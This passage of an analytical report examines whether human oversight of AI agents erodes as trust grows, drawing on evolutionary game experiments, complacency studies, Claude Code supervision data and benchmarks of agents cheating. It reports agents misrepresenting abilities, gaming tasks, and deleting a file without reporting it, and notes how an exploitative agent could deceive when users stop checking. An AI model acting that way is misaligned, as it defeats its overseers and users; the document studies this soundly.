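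One of their three games shows why. Each player either keeps one point or contributes it to a pool, which is doubled and divided equally among the group. Contributing a point returns half a point to the contributor in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Players saw how many others had cooperated but not who, so they could not retaliate against a particular cheat without also hurting everyone else. Here selection favors selfishness directly, so cooperation declines without vigilance having to fade first.

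### Strategies passed between generations

The experiment closest to the cycle described earlier used models from 2024. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a donation game in which the recipient received twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met more than once, but each donor saw what the recipient had given when it was last a donor, what the agent it gave to had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This was repeated for ten generations.

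Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative in three runs. GPT-4o agents became slightly less cooperative in all five. In several Gemini 1.5 Flash runs, cooperation rose and then fell in what Vallinder and Hughes call a "cooperation crash".

Indirect invasion would produce a crash after a period of success, but so could new agents writing less generous strategies for some unrelated reason. The rise and fall in resources alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. That would require knowing whether the agents had stopped responding to a recipient's record before the crash, and whether those who gave less then did better.

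The successful Claude agents seem to have moved the other way. A first-generation strategy set donations by averaging what the recipient and two earlier donors had given. A tenth-generation strategy weighted those donations separately and had a special rule for recipients who had given less than 24%. Ten generations may be too few for such rules to disappear, but in this example they became more elaborate as cooperation grew.

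Vallinder and Hughes also let agents spend their own resources to reduce a recipient's. Claude agents ended up with more resources when they had this option, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14.29% of encounters and ended up with fewer resources. The threat of punishment may have helped the Claude agents, but they punished so rarely that their willingness to punish could drift in a longer experiment.

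New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to change strategies in one direction when it rewrites them, cooperation can rise or fall even without selection. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule this out.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave populations of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their prompts. When one went bankrupt, a new agent with a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt replaced it. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for every token (fragment of text) they produced. The study also included the control that this problem requires, in which agents left at random and a randomly chosen agent supplied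 the next prompt.

| | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens per answer in round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 383 |

The rise under random replacement was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it was large enough to suggest that rewriting alone made prompts more careful. Without this control, all of the improvement in the first market would have seemed to come from selection.

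The market that charged for tokens suggests how selection could reduce vigilance. Shorter answers contained less working and so were wrong more often, although the market did not reward wrong answers. Checking a partner's work also uses tokens, so agents that checked less could spread in such a market even if nobody intended to discourage checking, just as ALLC players spread when monitoring lowers the payoff of players who do it. This remains a prediction, because Pilgrim and colleagues' agents did not deal with partners.

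A direct test of drift would start with agents prompted to check their partners. The prompts would mutate and spread while all partners were honest. The experimenter would then count how many prompts still called for checking, and only afterward introduce cheats. Replacing prompts at random would show whether rewriting tends to delete the checking instructions or add to them. The Claude results are weak evidence that models usually add detail. If they do, rewriting could slow the loss of vigilance.

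### Markets with dishonest agents

Agents can learn to exploit buyers without anyone telling them to. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. The deception developed as each agent reflected on its own results, without copying others.

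A cooperative model can also do poorly in a market that enforces its agreements. Tewolde and colleagues let agents propose and vote on contracts that attached payments to particular moves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 56% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with an average of 80% for all six models, though its results varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". Claude's results usually improved once selection had reduced the number of GPT-4o and Qwen agents, which occasionally defected.

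Records of past behaviour helped less than theory suggests. When partners changed every round, the models achieved 32% of the possible gain if they saw only their partner's past interactions, and 23% if they also saw the past interactions of that partner's earlier partners. The models even cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history.

Language models also differ in what they count as a good record. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge people's actions. The models largely agreed about how someone should treat a person in good standing, but disagreed about cooperation with people who had bad reputations. In an evolutionary model, these differences substantially changed how much cooperation survived. An agent that refuses to deal with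 a cheat might therefore gain or lose standing depending on which language model keeps the records.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ev-Trust*, propose a trust system for markets in which agents buy services from one another. They released the first version in December 2025. A provider can deliver good service, deliver poor service, commit fraud or refuse the job. The system works as follows:

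1. A buyer scores each provider by combining its own experience with the opinions of agents it trusts.
2. It chooses the provider with the highest score and offers a higher payment if the score is above a threshold. The provider can refuse a buyer that it does not trust.
3. Afterwards, the buyer updates its score. It considers how well the answer fits the request, whether it meets stated requirements, and how far it departs from the provider's usual answers.
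4. Providers take into account that a higher score will bring them more business later.

Honest service is stable if this future business outweighs the money saved by fraud:

α · r_H · ΔΨ > c_h − δ.

Here r_H is the higher payment, c_h is the cost of good service, δ is the cost of fraud including any penalty, and α is the weight that providers give to future business. ΔΨ is how much more likely buyers are to choose a trusted provider than a distrusted one. Suppose the payment is 15, good service costs 5 and fraud costs 1. Then α must be above 0.67 if trusted providers are 40 percentage points more likely to get the job, and above 2.67 if they are only 10 points more likely.

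Wang and colleagues tested the system with 100 agents running on GPT-5 Nano over 100 rounds, with new agents joining each round. Good service rose from 79% to 98% of completed transactions under the system, compared with a rise from 78% to 85% under EigenTrust, an established method that combines everyone's ratings into overall trust scores. When agents chose whatever offered the best immediate payoff, fraud and poor service came to dominate.

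Some dishonest providers began with good service and then switched to fraud, much like TUD. They took part in 9.5% of transactions under Ev-Trust, compared with 12.9% under EigenTrust and up to 23% under the other two systems tested. Ev-Trust was less effective at excluding providers that saved money through poor service, which took part in 14.2% of transactions, compared with 10.1% under EigenTrust.

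Wang and colleagues gave the agents honest, fraudulent or random roles in their prompts, so the agents did not drift into dishonesty or careless trust. GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperated in Affonso's games, provided good service here when its role called for it. Honest buyers always evaluated what they received, and evaluation took no effort. The paper's model therefore leaves out buyers who save effort by trusting everyone, and whose spread would reduce ΔΨ.

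The scores also detect a sudden switch to fraud more easily than a long-standing bias, because the switch changes the provider's usual answers. A travel agent that has always favoured hotels that pay its developer a commission may still meet every requirement the buyer stated, so its record would look good unless some buyer compared its bookings with the alternatives.

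## Laboratory experiments on how people monitor partners and machines

People, unlike the language models in those experiments, change as they play. Researchers can charge them for each check, count their checks, or plant a fault and see whether they find it. With these methods, researchers can distinguish a response to the cost of checking from a lapse in attention.

### How people treat one another

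Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked people to design strategies to play for them. Common choices included tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which never forgives a defection. Win-stay, lose-shift was rare, although it does well in many models. As players gain experience, they tend to settle on tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always defecting. Many who start by always defecting later switch to a cooperative strategy, and few switch back.

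Unconditional cooperators are usually a small minority, but their number is hard to estimate from moves alone, especially in the most cooperative groups, where they look like tit-for-tat players. Asking people for a complete strategy solves this problem, because they must state how they would respond to a defection. But as in Affonso's games, players see their partner's moves without having to check, so the results show that most cooperators would retaliate but don't show whether they would monitor.

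The models also depend on how often people try something new. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues measured this in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010) with 400 students in groups of 16. In each of 25 rounds, each student chose one move to play against four neighbours in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 cents, and defecting against a cooperator earned 40 cents. Among students with fixed neighbours, 38% of early choices did not fit the rule of copying the most successful player nearby. This share fell by about 4% per round, to roughly 15% by the end.

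The rate of random choice must be higher still, because a random pick between two moves matches the copying rule half the time. To reproduce the results, Traulsen and colleagues made their simulated players choose at random 76% of the time at first. Even when all four neighbours had made the same move as the student, defectors switched 25% of the time and cooperators 28%, though the cooperators' figure comes from only 45 cases.

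These rates are far above the 10% or so at which cooperation peaked in the simulations by Tkadlec and colleagues. But the students were changing moves, not strategies as in the models. Traulsen and colleagues also acknowledge that a student who defects among cooperators may be calculating that defection is profitable. The rates also fell over time. If people experiment less as they become familiar with a situation, long relationships will have less of the variation that protects vigilance in the models.

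The experiment also qualifies the case for assortment. Cooperation started at about 70% and declined whether students kept the same neighbours or got new ones each round. Stable clusters of cooperators did not form, because students changed their moves too often.

### Paying to check a partner

Goeschl and Jarke (2014), in *Trust, but verify?*, put a price on monitoring. They paired 152 students in Heidelberg for twelve rounds of a trust game. In each round, if the truster declined to trust, both players received 15 tokens. If the truster trusted and the partner cooperated, the truster received 30 and the partner 25. If the partner cheated, the partner received 50 and the truster 5. Each token was worth three cents, and students earned an average of €11.37, including a €3 attendance fee.

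Some trusters automatically learned what their partner had done. Others had to ask, which was either free or cost 5 tokens, a third of what they gained from a cooperative partner. Partners never knew whether the truster had checked.

| | Automatic information | Free checks | Checks cost 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which trusters trusted | 63.9% | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| Share of those rounds they monitored | Not applicable | 100% | 46.9% |
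| Trusters' share of joint payoff, rounds 1–6 | 49.8% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| Trusters' share of joint payoff, rounds 7–12 | 44.7% | 44.8% | 39.0% |

Charging for checks more than halved monitoring but did not reduce trust. Most trusters paid to check in the first round, but after the fifth round most did not. Much like a TUC player, they cut back only if they had seen their partner cooperate early on.

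When checks were free, trusters checked all 233 times they trusted, including in the last round. They did not become bored or careless in twelve rounds, so the decline in checking among those who had to pay for it looks like a response to price. A longer experiment, or one that gave participants other work, might have produced a different result.

Some of the decline also makes sense because everyone knew when the game would end. Suppose a partner who has started cheating will continue, and a truster who does not check will keep trusting. Detecting the cheating then saves the truster 10 tokens in each remaining round. A check after round 6 is worth its price if the partner is more than 8% likely to have started cheating. That threshold rises to 50% after round 11, and a check after round 12 is worthless. The experiment therefore cannot show how far monitoring would fall in a relationship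 with no fixed end.

Partners took advantage of the decline in monitoring. They correctly expected fewer checks as the game went on, and those who cheated estimated a 47% chance of being checked, compared with 68% among those who cooperated. Trusters did not anticipate this and expected partners to be equally honest whether checks were free or costly. Goeschl and Jarke suspect that some partners behaved well early on to earn trust without verification, which is the plan the trust-based defector (TUD) follows in the models.

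Each pair's total earnings hardly changed, so an observer who looked only at joint payoffs would have missed the trusters' loss.

Goeschl and Jarke describe a field experiment in which Daniel Nagin and colleagues varied how likely call-centre employees were to have their sales figures audited. Many employees cheated more when audits became less likely, but a significant share did not. In an experiment by David Dickinson and Marie-Claire Villeval, closer monitoring generally made people work harder. But when the same two people kept dealing with each other, it also took away some of their willingness to work, an effect the models omit.

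### Watching a machine while doing other work

Trusters in the Heidelberg experiment had little else to do, but people who supervise machines usually have other tasks, so even a glance at a display takes time from them. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it.

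The classic experiment is by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants used a simplified flight simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated system corrected engine faults. They had to step in whenever the system missed one. The system corrected either 87.5% or 56.25% of faults throughout for some participants, and alternated between those two rates every ten minutes for others.

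Participants caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants had no other tasks, they caught nearly all the failures in both conditions, so they knew how to detect them.

Some participants in the constant-reliability group had a system that missed almost half the faults, so its record did not justify monitoring it less closely. Its predictability may have reduced their attention. McNamara and colleagues' model produces a similar result for a different reason, because checking in the model is worthwhile only if partners differ in reliability.

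A fault is particularly easy to miss if it is the first. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. More participants noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People face a similar situation when a long-trusted AI agent first does something wrong, although the participants had used the automation for at most half an hour, not months.

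People can look at a fault without recognising it, so low detection rates do not measure how much they checked. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured checking directly in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers recorded which readings participants consulted before accepting a diagnosis and compared them with the readings needed to confirm it. Participants often accepted a diagnosis without consulting all the necessary readings.

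### When the thing to find is rare

Even people who do look are more likely to miss something they rarely find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to luggage screening. The last two columns of the table apply their miss rates to 1,000 images.

| Images containing a tool | Tools missed | Number missed per 1,000 images | Number found per 1,000 images |
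|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 | 465 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 | 84 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 | 7 |

If the tools were acts of cheating, someone who cheated rarely would succeed less often in total but would get away with more acts for each one detected. About three acts would go unnoticed for every seven detected at the lowest rate of cheating, compared with about one for every 13 at the highest. This ratio matters if a single discovery ends the relationship.

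Part of the effect may come from haste. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, and the extra misses disappeared. People had seen the rare targets but had pressed the usual key out of habit. In later experiments with more realistic luggage images, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. A chance to undo an approval would therefore probably help only with faults that are easy to see.

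It can also be reasonable to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. Suppose a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. A careful searcher should require 99 times stronger evidence to report a target that appears in 1% of images than one that appears in half of them, and so will miss a larger share of the rare targets. The searcher should use the same standard of evidence for both only if, for the rare target, a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. For people who check an AI agent's payments for fraud, a miss may well be that much worse, but a habit learned from ordinary errors would not reflect the difference.

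### Repeated advice from AI

People may begin with high confidence in a language model. *Human Trust of AI Agents* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of a paid laboratory experiment in which the same people played a guessing game against other people and against language models. Perfectly rational players who expect others to be perfectly rational all choose zero in this game. Participants chose zero more often against the models, and those who did so cited the models' reasoning ability and, unexpectedly, their tendency to cooperate. Participants had no partner to monitor, so the experiment shows only what they expected of the models.

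*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to such confidence over five conversations. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. The adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer, but the students were not told that it was an AI. Correct answers earned no reward.

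In the first four conversations, the adviser was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the student and was right about half the time, regardless of its earlier record. The table shows how often students adopted the adviser's answer when it disagreed with them.

| Adviser's record | First conversation | Fourth conversation | Fifth conversation |
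|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

The fifth column is not directly comparable with the others because it covers questions on which students had little confidence. About 40% would have switched by chance alone.

In the condition closest to a betrayal, an adviser that had been right four times argued for a false answer and persuaded 96% of the 24 students who heard it. They were no more resistant than students who heard a correct argument from an adviser with the same record.

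Yet most of those 24 students acted reasonably. If someone starts with no idea how accurate an adviser is, four correct answers out of four imply about an 83% chance that the next one is correct, while the students' own answers to the final questions were right about half the time. They had no way to know that this adviser would change, and the rules forbade looking anything up.

The mistake is much clearer among students whose adviser had always been wrong. By the same calculation, its next answer had about a 17% chance of being correct. With only two options, rejecting that answer was the better choice, but 61% of these students accepted it. Jones and colleagues suggest that a fluent argument may distract people from a poor record.

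In a summary of their four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who learned the correct answers relied on helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without this feedback, people relied on helpful models 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%, so a good record no longer gave a model an advantage. The second experiment, which tested 128 students using the original design without feedback, also showed no benefit from a helpful record.

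Reliance was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, so these findings don't fit the picture of trust that builds slowly until people stop checking. Someone who uses an AI agent without ever learning how its work turned out may therefore never go through a vigilant period. In the fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, and a good record helped the AI advisers more.

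Errors that people notice reduce their reliance, but not dramatically. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants saw an AI tool make one, three or five errors when generating diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it to earn a reward. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Whether the tool had failed at easy or hard tasks made no significant difference, although failure at an easy task might seem a stronger warning.

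Omissions are harder to notice than wrong answers. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes an event-planning task in which the AI's advice left out key information. Participants who received the advice rarely verified it. Those who worked without AI advice wrote less detailed answers but were more likely to include the missing information. An AI travel agent that never mentioned a cheaper hotel would benefit from the same failure to check.

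### When checking less is a mistake

The psychologist Neville Moray argued that missed faults do not prove complacency. Someone watching several displays cannot look at all of them at once, so even a person who divides attention perfectly will miss some faults. Before calling a person complacent, researchers therefore have to work out how often that person should have looked.

Few experiments meet this standard. Bahner and colleagues came close by defining which readings a full check required, but a full check is not always worth the time. The Heidelberg experiment set a clear price for each check and each betrayal, and most of what trusters did there is defensible. Participants in the flight simulator had no such prices, but their detection fell to 33% with a system that often failed, which is hard to explain as a sensible use of attention.

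People's own accounts suggest that they come to check less both deliberately and without noticing. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who use AI agents, said that they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or they were confident in the AI. Some did so deliberately to save effort. Others kept prompting and approving without thinking about the content, and did not always notice at the time that they had stopped paying attention. Unlike someone who chose to check less, a person who has not noticed the change has no reason to reverse it when the stakes rise.

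The distinction also matters less than it seems when the partner is exploitative. A good record is evidence of future reliability only if the partner behaves the same way when no one is watching. Trusters in Heidelberg drew a reasonable conclusion from their partners' early behaviour and still lost money, because some partners had behaved well only while they expected checks.

### After a betrayal

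Research on robots suggests that trust returns fairly quickly after a failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 30 participants rated their trust in a robot on a scale of 0 to 100. The average was 65.3 before they worked with it, 76.5 after it delivered materials successfully and 57.0 after it failed. When the robot apologised and showed a sad face, the average rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. After a second failure, in a different task, an apology recovered 38%. Trust ended slightly below where it had started.

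An explanation may work better. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 participants rated a robot nine times, and the robot broke their trust after the fourth rating. By the ninth, those who had received an explanation rated it 7.89 on average, nearly as high as before the breach. The others' average had partly recovered, to 6.21.

This helps a robot that made an honest mistake, but an exploitative agent could apologise or explain just as well, and language models are good at both. The ratings rose in response to what the robot communicated as well as what it did. They also measure what people felt, and someone who has forgiven a robot may still check its work more often than before.

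The choices of the students whose adviser was always wrong show more directly how much they relied on it. After several errors, they followed it in about a third of disagreements, but when they then met a question they were unsure about, they followed it in most disagreements. The caution people learn on familiar questions may therefore not carry over to the questions they are least able to judge for themselves.

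### The shortage of adversarial partners

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance when the machine would fail. The flight simulator's automation failed whether or not participants were watching, and GPT-4.5 gave false answers on a schedule, although its prompt allowed it to deceive. Only the Heidelberg experiment let partners decide when to cheat, and those partners were people. Laboratory studies may therefore underestimate how much an AI agent could gain if it could predict when its user had stopped checking.

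These experiments may also overestimate how well people would respond once they discovered the problem. Students with the always-wrong adviser recognised that it was often wrong, but they rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. Someone who mistakes deception for error might check only the difficult questions, and a deceptive agent that noticed this could mislead them on the easy ones.

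Researchers have measured reliance more often than monitoring. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they recorded scepticism, verification or reliance. One maze-solving experiment recorded only whether people accepted a wrong prediction. A different experiment recorded whether they copied or corrected false content, which also gives evidence of verification. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that none of the earlier work it reviews directly tests whether trust reduces verification in everyday chatbot use. Chatbot users can often check an answer quickly against another source, so they might do it routinely, however much they trust the chatbot.

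Perret and colleagues propose an experiment that would fill part of this gap. People would take advice from an AI agent, such as a shopping chatbot, and could pay to verify it, while the researchers varied how often the advice was correct. Researchers could also test exploitation by letting the agent choose when to give bad advice to one group, while a second group received the same amount at random times. If the first group lost more, the difference would measure how much the agent gained from choosing the timing.

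## Records of how people supervise AI in use

Companies that sell AI agents can observe how users supervise the agents over months, on work whose results matter to the users. The companies' records show which actions users approved and when they stepped in, but seldom whether the approved work was sound or whether anyone read it before approving it.

Most of the detailed data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code by default asked permission before editing a file or running a command. Users could switch to full auto-approve, which let it act without asking, and could interrupt it at any time.

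### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users among people who signed up after September 19, 2025. A turn is the agent's work from a user's prompt until the agent stops.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full auto-approve | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

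Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The reasons for interrupting only partly support this. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Smaller groups had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Only the first group clearly includes users who had noticed a problem with the content of the work.

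Experienced users' turns may also contain more actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt led to about five actions when the user was a novice at the task and twelve when the user was an expert. If new users' turns resemble novices' and experienced users' turns resemble experts', new users interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. Interruptions could therefore rise per turn while falling per action, though the comparison is rough because someone can be new to Claude Code and expert at the task.

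The two groups may also consist of different kinds of people. Anyone who signed up in late September and reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study in February averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start. New users got manual approval by default, so some of the increase could come from people discovering a setting that suits them. Anthropic takes the gradual rise as a sign of accumulating trust, but a changing mix of users could also produce a gradual rise.

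Some evidence suggests that looser supervision was justified. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In the study of expertise, users with at least intermediate knowledge of a task let the agent do more per prompt than novices did, but still reached verified success in 28% to 33% of sessions, compared with 15% for novices.

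Anthropic found that agents other companies build on Claude get less human supervision on complex tasks, where 67% of actions had some human involvement, than on the simplest ones, where 87% did. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with trust.

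Claude also stops to ask questions, and does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic counts this as a form of oversight, and it helps when an honest agent is unsure. But a user who waits for the agent's questions lets the agent decide when it is monitored, and an exploitative agent would have no reason to ask.

### What people do at a permission prompt

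In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these prompts with an automated reviewer called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change by reporting that people had approved 97% of the prompts and had started 25% of interactive sessions with the prompts bypassed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

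A 97% approval rate is weak evidence that users approve commands without reading them. If fewer than 3% of commands were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, so they evidently read some of what it showed them. However, users judge a plan by whether it matches what they want, and they may reject it because they have changed their minds. To answer a permission prompt, they have to judge whether a particular command is safe, and many may not know.

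Anthropic therefore tested people with commands known to be dangerous. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The drop from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, because each check took no more effort at the end than at the start. But even early on, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so declining vigilance explains only a small part of the failure. Most of these testers either never examined the prompts closely or could not recognise the danger.

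The experiment may exaggerate how careless people are with their own work, because the testers used a test environment where they had nothing to lose. The decline is also uncertain if testers who clicked fastest were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The testers would have stopped few of those, since they refused only six commands that auto mode allowed.

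Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference may not come from the quality of the reviewing, because users chose their own mode and the comparison excludes sessions that the systems did not flag.

### When people lose the skill to check

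A reviewer who has stopped paying attention can start again after a scare, but one who has lost the necessary skill needs time to regain it. The best-known evidence of such a loss is *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to spot growths in the bowel.

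Researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The AI was off in both sets of examinations, so the doctors could not have missed growths by leaving the search to it. They may have become worse at recognising growths, or lost the habit of searching the whole image because they were used to the system marking suspicious spots.

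The study did not randomise exposure to AI, and other things changed at the same time. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, which was also lower than the rate before AI was introduced. Deskilling could explain this if the AI made up for only part of the lost skill, but a change in the patients would have lowered detection both with and without AI.

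Programmers who learn with AI may never acquire the skills needed to check its code. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026), 52 mostly junior developers learned an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on debugging, the skill a person needs to find faults in an agent's code.

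In the evolutionary models, an ALLC player who switches to TFT immediately monitors as well as any other TFT player. If people instead need months to relearn how to check, a population will recover from an outbreak of cheating more slowly than the models predict, and cheats will do better in the meantime.

### What people say about checking

Surveys cover far more occupations than Claude Code's records, but their results depend heavily on what they ask. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, two thirds of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Sonar, which sells code review tools, reported in its 2026 *State of Code Developer Survey* that 48% of developers always checked AI-assisted code before adding it to a project, although 96% did not fully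 trust such code to work correctly.

Neither survey measures what share of AI output goes unchecked. Both would count someone who checks 95 answers out of 100 as careless, because that person has relied on AI without evaluating it and does not always check. The results also depend on what people regard as a check. A developer who glances at a command before approving it might truthfully report reviewing it, yet be no more likely than Anthropic's testers to notice that it was dangerous.

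*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions on which they had used AI at work. The workers reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in their own abilities. This fits the idea that trust reduces monitoring. But each person took part only once, so the survey cannot show whether anyone's checking declined with experience.

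### How often agents cheat

Whether less monitoring does harm depends on whether and how the AI agent fails its user. The agent can make an honest error, where it attempts the task and gets it wrong. It may game the task by satisfying the test for success without doing the work. It may have a commercial bias and steer the user towards whatever benefits the developer or a paying partner. It may also deliberately betray the user, as TUD does, by behaving well until the user trusts it and then taking advantage.

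Researchers have measured gaming most systematically, usually under the name "reward hacking". The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own tests in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results from the same test. The last column of the table is the average number of runs a user would have to check to find one cheat, if every check worked.

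| Model | Runs with cheating | Checks per cheat found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 1.6 |

If each check costs £5, as in the earlier example of padded invoices, finding one cheat costs £625 with GPT-6.2 Astra and about £8 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The same amount of monitoring could therefore be wasteful with one model and far too little with another.

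The rates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates may also differ from those in a particular workplace, where agents have different tasks and opportunities to cheat. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

In one of Faisal's examples of such cheating, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent's user would have seen a completed task, while the other team lost the file.

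Estimates of cheating also depend on how closely someone checks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) had 22 models attempt 23 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark and audited each of the 1,518 runs. When the models were not instructed against cheating, 37.1% of their apparent successes involved it. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark, and another study in 3.4% of successful runs. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the audits covered different models and NIST also counted failed runs, but differences this large suggest that the earlier audits missed a lot of cheating.

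The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found the same behaviour in its cybersecurity tests. All five models AISI examined tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI calls this "cheating" without necessarily implying that the models intended to deceive, but warns that the behaviour could mislead users when success is hard to verify.

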